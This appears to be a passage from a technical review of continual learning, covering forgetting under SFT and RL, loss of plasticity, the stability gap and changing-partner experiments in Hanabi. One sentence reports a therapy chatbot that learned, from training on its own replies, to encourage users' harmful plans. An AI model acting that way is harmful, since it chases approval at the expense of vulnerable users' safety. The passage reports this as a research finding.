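Since g_ref is an average, A-GEM can allow a step that helps one group and harms another. Suppose the nurses' gradient is (3, 0), the lawyers' is (−1, 0) and the electricians' is (1, 1). The memory holds equal numbers of nurses and lawyers, so g_ref is (1, 0). Its dot product with the electricians' gradient is 1, so A-GEM leaves the step unchanged. But the dot product of the lawyers' and electricians' gradients is −1, so the lawyers' loss rises. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's original method would have detected the conflict because it checks every earlier group separately, but this requires a separate gradient calculation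 for each one.

The check is also reliable only for small steps. Because the loss is curved, a large step can raise the loss on the stored examples even if the gradients agree, so a high learning rate weakens the protection.

When two groups want opposite things, projection can stop learning almost entirely. Suppose the assistant can adjust only one number, the length of its answers. It has settled on the length nurses prefer, but electricians want longer answers. The nurses' gradient is zero at that length, so projection leaves the first step towards the electricians' preference unchanged. After that step, the two groups' gradients point in opposite directions, and projection cancels every later step, apart from noise. A network with millions of weights usually has other directions to move in, and projection works best when it does. A later section reports how EWC, replay and A-GEM performed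 with changing partners in Hanabi.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Developers often fine-tune a language model on answers written by people or by another model, which is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). In *on-policy* training, the model writes the answers itself and the developers reward the good ones. The usual form is *reinforcement learning* (RL). With GRPO, a common RL algorithm, the model answers each request x several times and the update minimises

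−average of A(x, y) log π(y | x), with y drawn from π

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y, and A is that answer's reward compared with the rewards of the other answers to the same request. Answers that do better than the rest become more likely, and the others less so. SFT uses the same formula with A = 1 and with y supplied from outside.

RL in this form stores nothing from earlier groups and has no term that protects what it learned from them, yet it appears to cause less forgetting than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can, rewarding only success. Each method's settings affect both how much it learns and how much it forgets, so they trained dozens of versions and compared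 the best trade-offs each method could reach. As performance on the new task improved, scores on older abilities barely changed with RL but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with substantial losses in older abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict the forgetting whatever the training method. Changes in the size of the weights did not do so consistently. What did was the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π on the new task's requests:

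KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) ln[π₀(y) / π(y)]

For example, suppose the office assistant answers a harbour clerk's request with a correct list 60% of the time, a correct paragraph 10% of the time and something wrong 30% of the time. Two ways of training it both reduce the errors to 1%. One keeps lists six times as common as paragraphs, and the divergence is 0.78. The other makes the assistant write paragraphs 98% of the time, and the divergence is 3.25. The second also changes the balance between lists and paragraphs, which had nothing to do with the errors. On Shenfeld and colleagues' account, the assistant will also have forgotten more.

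Shenfeld and colleagues first tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise pictures of clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even answer counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. Plotted against the KL divergence, the forgetting of clothes followed a single curve, whether the network was trained with RL or with SFT on different sets of labels. The curve explained 96% of the variation (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% for the language models. They attribute the lower figure to noise in estimating both quantities.

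Two further experiments suggest that forgetting depends more on the answers a model is trained on than on the training algorithm. In the digit experiment, the researchers could calculate which fully correct labels were closest to what the network already did, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In the other experiment, a new model trained with SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model retained as much as the RL-trained model had.

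RL tends to find nearby solutions because it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives at least occasionally, whereas SFT can train the model on answers it would never give. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that on-policy training retained more earlier learning whether or not the algorithm penalized wrong answers. Another research group had proposed that penalty as the reason for RL's advantage.

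### How far the rule about divergence goes

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reached the same broad result with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. The researchers trained the models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then measured how far accuracy fell on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety tests. SFT usually needed a high learning rate to score well on the new task, and at that rate the models forgot a lot. At a rate ten times lower they forgot less, but they also learned less of the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. RL raised scores on the new task without noticeably lowering the others.

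SFT pushes a model to cover every answer in its training data. RL pushes it towards answers that earn a reward, and it can ignore other good answers. Researchers usually expect RL to forget more, since it can abandon old answers quickly. Chen and colleagues tested this with bell curves in place of language models. One fixed curve represented old knowledge and another represented the new task, and they measured how much the model's own curve overlapped each.

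When the model had only one curve, the SFT-like method forgot less than the RL-like method, as expected. By the time the overlap with the new task had risen by 0.9, the SFT-like method had lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old knowledge and the RL-like method had lost 0.70. When the model had two curves, one of which already covered the old knowledge, the SFT-like method lost 0.12 of the old overlap. The RL-like method moved the other curve to the new task and left the old one almost untouched.

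The single curve resembles an assistant with one style for everybody, which can adapt to the electricians only by giving up the style that suits the nurses. The pair of curves resembles an assistant that can already answer in more than one way. If the comparison holds for real agents, on-policy training protects an agent's performance with an old group only where the agent has a separate way of answering the new one.

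One of Chen and colleagues' results complicates the rule in *RL's Razor*. They tried SFT on only the correct answers from the starting model. These answers keep their original proportions, as in the version of the assistant that wrote six lists for every paragraph, so they should be close to ideal training data. Yet the models forgot considerably more than RL-trained models that learned the new task equally well. This doesn't refute the rule, which concerns how far the trained model has moved, not where its training data came from. Repeated training on a fixed sample at a high learning rate may move a model well beyond the proportions in that sample, so developers cannot assume that good training data will keep the model close to where it started.

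SFT caused substantially less forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the requests, which takes less compute than doing so at every step. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty that many RL systems impose for moving away from the starting model, forgetting hardly changed, except in Llama models learning to follow instructions.

A model can also learn from its own earlier versions through *distillation*, which trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) store a copy of the model's adapter after each task. When they replay an old example, they train the current model to match the copy saved after that example's task. They varied which model acted as the teacher and what its outputs contained, and concluded that the teacher works mainly as an anchor that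 keeps the current model from moving far, whereas the usual explanation is that the old model passes on its knowledge. This fits the findings on RL, but the method requires developers to store old examples and old adapters.

These results are encouraging for a single switch to a new task with a clear test of success, but they are harder to apply to groups of people. The KL divergence is a single number measured on the new group's requests, and Shenfeld and colleagues used it to predict average performance on a set of unrelated tests, so it would not show whether performance had dropped for the nurses or for the lawyers.

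An agent also cannot learn an answer that it never gives. If the assistant interprets "discharge" as unloading a ship once in a thousand attempts, eight attempts at a request will include the right meaning less than 1% of the time. Otherwise, all eight answers are wrong and earn the same reward, so the assistant learns nothing from GRPO. If it chose the right meaning once in ten attempts, that meaning would appear in 57% of requests. When a group's convention is unfamiliar, the assistant may need to be given a few examples before this training can work.

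Staying close to the starting model limits how much earlier learning is lost in training, but it does not affect whether users reward the right behavior. A computer can check an arithmetic answer, while an assistant's users can only say whether they were satisfied. The therapy chatbot that learned to encourage harmful plans also trained on its own replies.

### Maintenance models at Bosch

Predicting machine failures avoids some of these difficulties, because whether a part failed is not a matter of opinion. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of maintenance data from Bosch covering 25 product configurations. New configurations entered production while earlier ones stayed in use, so a failure-prediction model had to learn the new ones without getting worse on the old. The machines produce so much sensor data that keeping it all and retraining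 from scratch was often impractical.

The study combined continual-learning methods with robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that still work when conditions are worse than expected. It compared continual learning with plain fine-tuning, with methods that adapt a model to a new setting or update it as data arrive, and with separate models for each configuration. Compared with these baselines, continual learning predicted failures better and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40%.

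The comparison with separate models is the most informative because separate models do not forget earlier configurations. Their weaker results therefore suggest that data from one configuration helps a model learn the others. A new configuration has little data of its own at first, and a shared model can also draw on data from the others.

The result concerns learning from each new configuration's data while keeping the earlier ones in service. The 40% figure does not measure performance on a twenty-sixth configuration before any of its data arrive. It also comes from experiments on maintenance data, so a factory using the model might save more or less. Still, five years and 25 real configurations make a harder test than 20 rotations of the same digits.

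### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Groups that need different answers to identical requests force a trade-off, as in the two-group example, but most of the losses in this section have other causes. The robot trained with EWC learned less than it could have, and SFT changed model behavior that could have stayed the same. The small network in *RL's Razor* could keep its knowledge of clothes largely because the digit task had many correct solutions, some of them close to where the network started. If a group accepts only one exact answer, there is no closer solution to choose.

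Developers can also leave the balance between old and new tasks to be chosen after training. In *Pareto Continual Learning*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) criticise replay methods for fixing one balance when the best balance changes over time. Their model takes the desired balance as an extra input and learns a range of *Pareto optimal* solutions, which means that no other solution is better for one objective without being worse for the other. The system can then choose among these solutions for each use. Lai and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several datasets, and suggest that training with many balances also helps the model generalise.

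In the two-group example, such a model would learn x as a function of the weight α placed on A's loss:

x(α) = (α − 4(1 − α)) / (α + 4(1 − α))

With α at 0.5, the answer is again −0.6. At 0.9 it is 0.38, and at 1 it is A's own optimum. If the system can identify which population a user belongs to, it can set α to 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, giving each user their own population's optimum. Without some clue about who is asking, it still has to use one compromise for everyone.

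Old material can also improve the learning of new tasks. Meng and colleagues use replay for this purpose, and first ask when any help is possible. They define the *headroom* of a task with N training examples as

accuracy with a much larger set of examples − accuracy with N examples

Data from another task is unlikely to help with a new task if more of the new task's own data would hardly help. On one set of arithmetic questions, accuracy was 0.397 with 10 examples and 0.588 with 500. Mixing in data from a well-chosen earlier task raised accuracy at 10 examples by 0.066, about as much as another 10 examples of the new task would have. Replaying all the earlier tasks equally gave less than half that gain. On the five classification tasks tested, the benefit shrank as the number of examples grew, and mixing eventually hurt performance.

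In another experiment, starting from the weights learned on an earlier task instead of replaying its data gave no clear benefit. Later updates erased what the old weights had contributed, whereas replay kept supplying information about the earlier task throughout training.

Meng and colleagues choose what to replay by running a few examples of the new task through a fixed copy of the model and recording a short numerical signature. They then replay mostly from the earlier tasks with the most similar signatures. If the harbour clerks arrived with only ten corrected answers, this method might select the nurses' paperwork and leave out the electricians' manuals. Replay is usually meant to protect old tasks, so some earlier methods replay more of the least similar ones, which are most at risk of being forgotten. Meng and colleagues protect the old tasks with distillation instead, so they can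 choose replay examples that help with the new one.

Their gain comes during training on the new task, so it differs from zero-shot performance with a group the agent has never met. A later section covers such groups, including several protective methods that failed on brain recordings (EEG) from new people.

### When keeping an old preference is an error

All these methods assume that what the agent learned earlier is still worth keeping. That is often false in recommender systems, which choose films, songs or products for each user. A user who bought a pram three years ago no longer wants to see prams. A system that keeps recommending them is perfectly stable by the usual measure, but its recommendations are wrong.

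Continual-learning methods tend to treat a network's weights as a memory and all forgetting as damage. In a recommender, however, an outdated preference influences every recommendation and makes the current preference harder to learn. Developers therefore need to optimise plasticity explicitly. If they only minimise forgetting, they will reward the system for keeping preferences that its users have dropped. Networks can also lose the ability to learn for internal reasons, which the next section describes.

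The same thing happens to whole groups. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* gives an example from computer networks, where prices and workloads change, so the best settings for a request change even when its wording stays the same. A stored example then pairs a current request with an outdated answer. If half of each training batch comes from memory and 30% of the stored answers are outdated, 15% of the batch trains the agent on outdated answers. EWC has a similar weakness because it makes the weights behind the old answer hard to change, and A-GEM may block the update that would correct it.

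Performance tests can hide the mistake. If the developers test the assistant against last year's answers, an assistant that has learned the hospital's new discharge procedure will appear to have forgotten. To fill in the score matrix, the developers need current answers for the earlier groups, so they have to go back to the nurses from time to time. They can also use the new answers to identify which stored examples to correct or delete, which they can't tell from the age of an example or the importance of a weight.

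A recommender has an advantage here because most of its users keep coming back, and their latest choices show what has changed. The office assistant may have no contact with the nurses for a year. Until they return, it has no evidence about whether their preferences have changed, so the developers have to decide how long to trust the old ones. Procedures and legal terms may deserve more protection than a preference for short answers, but the weights aren't labelled by which of these they store.

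## Networks that stop learning, and drops in performance after a switch

Most of the methods so far trade off serving the current group against serving earlier ones, but two effects don't fit that tradeoff. The first is *loss of plasticity*, in which a network can become worse at learning from any new group after long training, even while it also forgets the old ones. The second is the *stability gap*, a temporary drop in performance. For example, an agent can serve the nurses well before and after it learns from the electricians but fail them for a while in between.

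### Losing the ability to learn

Reports of loss of plasticity in neural networks first appeared in the psychology literature around 2000. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested for it systematically with modern methods. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into thousands of small tasks in which a network learned to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses, before moving on to another pair. The pairs did not get harder over time, so a falling score on new pairs would mean that the network was learning less well. The network scored up to 88% on the early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, it did at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, at every learning rate they tried.

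Full replay, which means training on all the old data along with the new, can protect old knowledge and still leave a network worse at learning. In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise five categories of photograph, then ten, and so on up to 100, each time using the images from every category so far. They compared it with new networks that learned the same categories from scratch. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 categories the network did worse than the new ones, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

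The effect was more dramatic in a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, a standard algorithm did worse and worse after each change. Even with constant friction, the robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. Its training data still changed when the friction was constant, because the robot had different experiences as its way of walking changed.

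### What changes inside the network

Each hidden *unit* in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and many units output zero whenever that sum is negative. If that happens for every example, the unit's gradient is also zero, so the weights leading into it stop changing and the unit is *dead*. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a series of tasks, each of which shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way. After 800 tasks, up to a quarter of the units had died.

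The weights also kept growing. Large weights tend to make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows learning.

Meanwhile, the units became more alike. A measure of their diversity is the *effective rank* of a layer:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

where pₖ is the relative strength of the layer's kth independent pattern of activity. Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is 1.18, so the layer does little more than a single unit could. That may be enough for the electricians' requests, but it is a poor starting point for a group whose requests differ in other ways.

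These changes explain only part of the effect. Dropout made the loss of plasticity worse, although the three measures were much the same as in ordinary training. Mirzadeh and colleagues' stable recipe includes dropout, so a choice that reduces forgetting over 20 tasks may hinder learning over hundreds. The popular optimiser Adam did very badly on the shuffled digits, and about 60% of the units in the network it trained died.

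### Resetting little-used units

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose is *continual backpropagation*. (Backpropagation is the standard way of calculating a network's gradients.) After each ordinary update, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It updates a usefulness score for each unit: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights.
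2. It sets aside units that are still new, meaning that they have had fewer than a chosen number of updates.
3. It multiplies the number of remaining units by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a counter.
4. When the counter passes 1, it resets the least useful of these units and subtracts 1 from the counter. The unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights, score and age all return to zero.

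The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't affect the network's answers until training changes them. Its usefulness also starts at zero, so without the protection in step 2 the algorithm might reset it again immediately. In the experiment with 100 categories, resetting about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 (a replacement rate of 0.00001) was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity.

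A simpler remedy, *L2 regularisation*, pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With it, the network that learned pairs of photographs kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. It helped less on the shuffled digits, because units continued to die.

Resetting units could be risky for an agent that serves several groups, since a unit that seems useless for current requests may matter to a group that is absent. Suppose one of the office assistant's units responds only to hospital requests. After 500 updates on the electricians' requests, its usefulness score has fallen to 0.7% of its old value, and the algorithm may reset it. Dohare and colleagues either measured performance only on new tasks or kept training on the old categories, so their experiments do not show how much performance would drop for an absent group.

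### Larger language models lose plasticity later

The networks in those experiments were far smaller than today's language models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested whether size prevents the problem, using the repeating cycle of languages and the Vietnamese tests described earlier. Their models learned from English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion new tokens each time a language came up. The models had 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary.

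The score for each Vietnamese test is the area under the loss curve, so a smaller area means faster learning. In most models, the area shrank at first because practice with other languages helped with Vietnamese. In the largest model, it fell by more than 1.5%. But it eventually began to grow in every model. The table shows how many visits to a language each model had completed when its smoothed area was smallest.

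| Weights | Visits before learning worsened |
|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 |
| 12 million | 6 |
| 27 million | 16 |
| 39 million | 18 |
| 53 million | 54 |
| 83 million | 54 |
| 106 million | 62 |
| 314 million | 118 |

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues summarise the trend for a model with P weights as

visits = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the onset by about 77%. The formula is only a rough fit. For the model with 53 million weights, it gives 32 visits instead of the actual 54. It predicts an onset after 360 visits, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with a billion weights, and after about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion.

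The first prediction agrees with Springer and colleagues (2025), who found that billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after pretraining on more than 2 trillion tokens. But Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, found that this depends partly on how fine-tuning begins. They fine-tuned a billion-weight model from several points in its pretraining. Performance declined with longer pretraining when they switched abruptly to the new data, but held steady or improved when they started with the pretraining data and phased in the new data. Some of the apparent loss of plasticity may therefore be damage from the abrupt switch.

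Liu and Mou (2026) argue in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that most experiments in the field switch tasks abruptly, and so may exaggerate how severe the loss of plasticity would be under realistic conditions. But networks can lose plasticity without abrupt switches. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their models with 5, 12 and 27 million weights on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these also became slower to learn Vietnamese.

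The effect is also much milder in language models than in the earlier experiments. The area under a curve changes by a small percentage, while Dohare and colleagues' networks lost most of the advantage of hidden layers. The area also depends on the loss at the start of the test, so it can grow because the model starts with less information relevant to Vietnamese, even if it learns just as quickly.

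The cause of the plasticity loss remains unclear. In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive. But the model with 12 million weights lost the most plasticity, and it kept getting worse even after its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

### How many switches an agent can bear

The language experiment is the closest of these to an agent that alternates between groups, since the model keeps returning to the same eight languages. But it can't show how many switches are safe, because each switch also added another 5 billion tokens of training. The models that trained on a constant mixture lost plasticity without any switches, so the total amount of training must matter too. Dohare and colleagues varied only the number of switches on the shuffled digits, keeping the total at 48 million examples and changing the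 task every 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million examples. The network lost plasticity in all three cases.

The largest of these models learned less well after 118 visits, or 590 billion tokens. If only total training mattered, an assistant that learned from 20 million tokens of users' requests a day would take about 80 years to reach that total from requests alone. But pretraining also counts towards the total, so an assistant may have lost some plasticity before it has any users. The billion-weight model that Watts and colleagues fine-tuned had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, over twice the number at which learning was predicted to start worsening in a model of its size.

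Researchers have tested the claim that long training can make learning slower in experiments with images, simulated robots and languages. We can still only guess how many switches between groups of users an assistant could handle. Frequent switches between small groups could do more harm than we would expect from the number of tokens, or less if the groups have more in common than Japanese and German do.

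### The stability gap

Experimenters usually test a network on old tasks only after it has finished training on a new one. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested it after every update and found that accuracy on old tasks often fell sharply just after a switch, then partly recovered. They recorded the lowest accuracy on each earlier task after the network had learned it, and averaged these minimums.

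In one experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, with about 500 updates for each pair, while it replayed stored examples of the earlier ones. Its lowest accuracy on each earlier pair averaged 73.0% when it was tested after every update, but 91.3% when it was tested every 100 updates, because the less frequent tests missed most of the drop. On photographs in 100 categories, which the network learned five at a time, final accuracy averaged 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy on each earlier group averaged 0.5%.

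The gap was larger when successive tasks differed more. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on three rotated versions of the digits and varied the angle between them. Increasing the angle from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 points but lowered the average minimum accuracy from 94.3% to 69.2%. Two groups could therefore look almost equally compatible after training, even if accuracy had temporarily dropped much further for one of them.

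### Why the protection comes too late

By the time a new group arrives, the agent has usually settled near a minimum of the loss on its stored examples, so the gradient from those examples is close to zero. The new group's gradient is large and almost entirely determines the first few updates. The gradient from the stored examples grows large enough to pull the weights back only after these updates have damaged performance on those examples. De Lange and colleagues conclude that replay preserves old knowledge partly by relearning it.

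The two-group example from earlier shows how this can produce a temporary drop in performance. The agent starts at A's optimum, x = 1, and then trains on an equal mixture of A's and B's examples. A's gradient is zero at x = 1, so the whole first step comes from B. With plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, x moves steadily to the compromise at −0.6, and A's loss rises to 1.28 without exceeding it. Many networks train with *momentum*, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. When 90% of the previous step is added, x overshoots the compromise and reaches −1.77 by the sixth update. A's loss peaks at 3.85, three times its final value, before x returns to the compromise and settles. A test run only at the end would miss this temporary rise, because A's final loss is 1.28 with or without momentum.

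*Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) supports this explanation. It reports gaps even when the network trains on all the data so far. The gaps were clearest with momentum and Adam, which both overshoot at a switch, and clearing their accumulated values from earlier steps often made the gap smaller. In one experiment, a network first learned two kinds of vehicle. It forgot very little about them while learning about animals, but forgot more when the last task involved vehicles again. Tasks with similar inputs but different answers may therefore interfere most, as when nurses and electricians both ask about a "discharge".

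Weight penalties do not eliminate the drop in performance either. EWC's penalty exerts no pull at the moment of the switch, because no weight has moved yet. De Lange and colleagues found drops with both EWC and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient method. The drop was larger with the gradient method than with ordinary replay.

### Making the switch gentler

Patil and colleagues' method, *loss smoothing*, weakens the new group's pull at the start. The agent minimises

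(1 − α) × old loss + α × new loss

and α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a chosen number of updates. The old examples' gradient then has time to grow before the new group's gradient reaches full strength. On a sequence of five image tasks, a version of this method that kept replaying old examples made the drop after each switch much smaller. In sequences of 100 tasks, smoothing also helped networks learn the later tasks, so it may reduce both problems in this section. Spreading the transition over the whole of each task, however, made the networks learn less.

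The method requires old data and a signal that the group has changed. It would work better for an assistant that spends months with each profession than for one whose users alternate every hour, because a new group might leave before α reached 1.

Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, limit how far the weights can move. Their optimiser measures how far the weights are from their values at the end of the previous task. If the weights pass a set limit, the optimiser strengthens a pull back towards those values, and it relaxes the pull once the weights are within the limit again. They trained an adapter on a fixed image model through 100 tasks, each with two new categories. Final accuracy was 73.1% with STABLE and 0.66% with Adam, barely above the 0.5% expected from guessing. An adapter that learned all the categories together reached 79.9%. Clearing Adam's accumulated averages at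 each switch made almost no difference.

With ten tasks and a different image model, ordinary training with Adam still reached 64%. The collapse over 100 tasks came from repeated forgetting, not from an inability to learn. Forgetting could therefore limit how many switches an unprotected agent can handle long before loss of plasticity does. STABLE's pull on the weights starts to grow only after they have moved too far, so performance could still drop temporarily after each switch, even though final accuracy is good.

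### Who is harmed during a switch

These drops could affect members of earlier groups who use the agent just after it starts learning from another group. If the office assistant updates itself while in use, a nurse could get bad advice on the electricians' first day, even if the assistant would have answered correctly the day before and the week after. If the groups alternate every hour, performance could drop for someone at every switch. De Lange and colleagues also warn that an attacker who controls some of the training data could cause such drops deliberately.

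These experiments, mostly on images, show that performance drops after a switch, but not how the drop affects users. The networks also moved on to new tasks instead of returning to old ones, so the results do not show whether the drop shrinks as an agent alternates repeatedly between the same groups.

A company could avoid exposing users to the drop by training a copy of the assistant and releasing it only after its scores with every earlier group have recovered. The electricians would wait longer for improvements, and a score that never fully recovers would still be a loss. Keeping a separate, fixed part of the network for each group prevents the drop, but the nurses gain nothing from what the assistant learns later.

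## An experiment with changing partners in the card game Hanabi

Few experiments test an agent with its current group, earlier groups and unfamiliar groups. Nekoei and colleagues did this with Lifelong Hanabi, in which one agent plays the card game with a series of partners. Each partner counts as a group because agents that learned the game separately follow different conventions.

### The game and the partners

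Hanabi cards come in five colours and are numbered from 1 to 5, and players have to stack each colour in that order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint about the colours or numbers in a partner's hand. Each hint uses up one of the team's eight hint tokens. A discard brings one back but may throw away a card the team needs.

The researchers first trained more than 100 agents by self-play. They then took ten agents from each of ten training methods and had every pair play 5,000 games. They recorded each pair's average score, called the *cross-play score*. If two agents do well with copies of themselves but badly with each other, their conventions probably conflict. The cross-play score therefore measures how different two groups are, which most image experiments have no way to do.

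The learning agent was an *independent Q-learner*, which estimates how many points each possible move will lead to and treats its partner as part of the environment. After learning Hanabi in self-play, it trained with five partners in turn, whose weights stayed fixed. The results below come from the "hard" sequence, in which the learner started with low scores.

During training, the researchers regularly tested the learner with each of the five partners. For the few-shot test, the learner first made 50 updates to its weights, each on a batch of 32 stored samples of play with the partner in that test. Ten updates helped much less, and more than 50 added little.

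After the fifth partner, the learner played with 20 held-out agents, two from each of the ten training methods. Twelve came from methods that neither the learner nor its partners had used. The other eight came from methods that the learner or its partners had used, and one of these had the same training method and network design as one of the partners.

### Scores with current and earlier partners

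The table shows averages over five runs. Scores are fractions of the maximum 25 points, so 0.40 means 10 points. "Plain" means training without protection for earlier learning.

| Training | Optimiser | Zero-shot average | Zero-shot forgetting | Few-shot average | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Adam | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Online EWC | Adam | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
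| Replay | Adam | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| A-GEM | Adam | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Plain | SGD | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Online EWC | SGD | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Replay | SGD | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| A-GEM | SGD | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| All partners at once | Adam | 0.70 | 0 | 0.77 | – |
| All partners at once | SGD | 0.50 | 0 | 0.51 | – |

The last column averages the learner's best zero-shot score with each of the first four partners and its final score with the fifth. This equals the zero-shot average plus four-fifths of the forgetting, because forgetting is measured for only four of the five partners.

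With plain Adam, the learner came to play well with each partner. Its best scores averaged nearly 22 points, but its final scores averaged below 10. With plain SGD, it learned much less and its scores fell much less. Of the sequential methods, replay with SGD had both the lowest forgetting, 0.05, and the lowest best scores.

When training included all the partners at once, Adam's average rose to 0.70, while SGD's was 0.50, no better than plain SGD's average with the partners in sequence. Forgetting therefore accounted for little of SGD's weakness, and SGD's low forgetting is weak evidence of stability.

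The optimiser's own contribution is also unclear. Adam scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the same learning rate can produce very different steps under Adam and SGD. Changing the optimiser therefore also changed how far the weights moved. SGD might have learned and forgotten more with a higher learning rate, and Adam might have done less of both with a lower one. To separate the optimiser's effect from that of step size, experimenters would have to compare Adam and SGD at settings where they learn to play with the current partner equally well.

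A little practice changed the ranking of Adam and SGD. Plain Adam rose from 0.39 to 0.52 and tied with plain SGD, which did not improve. With replay and A-GEM, Adam started behind SGD and overtook it after the practice. The fast learner in the one-number model likewise overtook the slow one after a few observations. An agent that can practise briefly with a returning partner may therefore do better with Adam, even though its first games would go worse.

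Among the sequential methods, online EWC with Adam had the best average both before and after practice. It still trailed simultaneous training by 0.15, or nearly four points a game. A-GEM with Adam forgot as much as plain Adam. Replay did better with a larger memory. In a sequence of ten partners, replay did better when it favoured moves whose value the learner had predicted badly than when it sampled uniformly or favoured moves with large rewards.

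### More practice with one partner can hurt the next

When the learner began training with a new partner, its average score with the partners it had not yet trained with rose at first, then fell as the training continued. Nekoei and colleagues suggest that the learner first picks up skills that also help with other partners, then may overfit to the current one.

The set of future partners stays the same while the learner trains with one partner, so this rise and fall cannot come from a change in which partners remain. The learner may be overfitting to the current partner's conventions, but it could also be losing general skills, for example, or conventions from an earlier partner that would have helped with a later one. Experimenters could check by testing it with new agents that share the current partner's conventions. High scores with those agents and falling scores with others would support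 overfitting.

If the pattern is reliable, stopping training early with each partner should help with future partners, but Nekoei and colleagues did not test this. They chose the order of partners at random and left its effect for later work, so the best stopping point might depend on the order.

### Scores with unseen agents

The next table gives scores out of 25 before and after training with the five partners. The *auxiliary task* is an extra exercise during self-play, in which the agent learns to predict the cards in its own hand. This task requires the true identities of those cards during training.

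| Training | With copies of itself | With 20 unseen agents |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 23.89 → 20.91 | 8.23 → 16.32 |
| Replay, after self-play with the auxiliary task | 23.80 → 22.34 | 17.84 → 19.17 |
| All partners at once | 23.89 → 20.93 | 8.23 → 17.88 |

Training with several partners raised the ordinary learner's score with strangers by 8.09 points using replay and 9.65 using simultaneous training. But the researchers had chosen the independent Q-learner with the lowest cross-play score as the starting agent, which left unusual room for improvement. The agent that had practised the auxiliary task already scored 17.84 with strangers and gained only 1.33 points more.

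Its final score of 19.17 was slightly above the rival methods' best result, 18.51. The comparison favours the rival methods, because the researchers picked the agent from each one that did best with the same 20 test agents. The average agent trained by the method that reached 18.51 scored 17.01.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, which needs less computation, has the training partner make random moves. It also helped agents play with partners trained by other methods, raising their average scores by 0.9 to 2.2 points. The ordinary learner in this experiment gained more, although the two studies used different agents and tests.

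The replay learner averaged 16.3 points with the unseen agents, but at most 12.5 with the five partners it had trained with. The researchers had chosen those five to be difficult, while many of the unseen agents were easier to play with, so the difference does not show that unfamiliar partners are easier in general. The learner's gain over its own starting score is therefore more informative than a comparison between the two sets of partners.

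All three learners became worse at playing with copies of themselves, which were in effect an earlier group that the learners had stopped practising with. The measure of forgetting does not include this loss because it covers only the five partners.

SGD generally led to better scores with the unseen agents than Adam. Among the sequential methods, replay with SGD gained the most, although it had learned to play with its own partners least well. This fits the one-number model, where the slow learner starts closer to a new group. However, the learner could not practise with the unseen agents in these tests, so they cannot show whether Adam would have overtaken SGD after a few games.

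### How quickly agents adapt to a new partner

Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, studied such practice directly. They measured an agent's *adaptation regret*, which is the total number of points it falls short of a chosen upper limit while adapting to a partner. For learner i and partner j over T games, it is

R = T × C − expected sum of the scores in those T games

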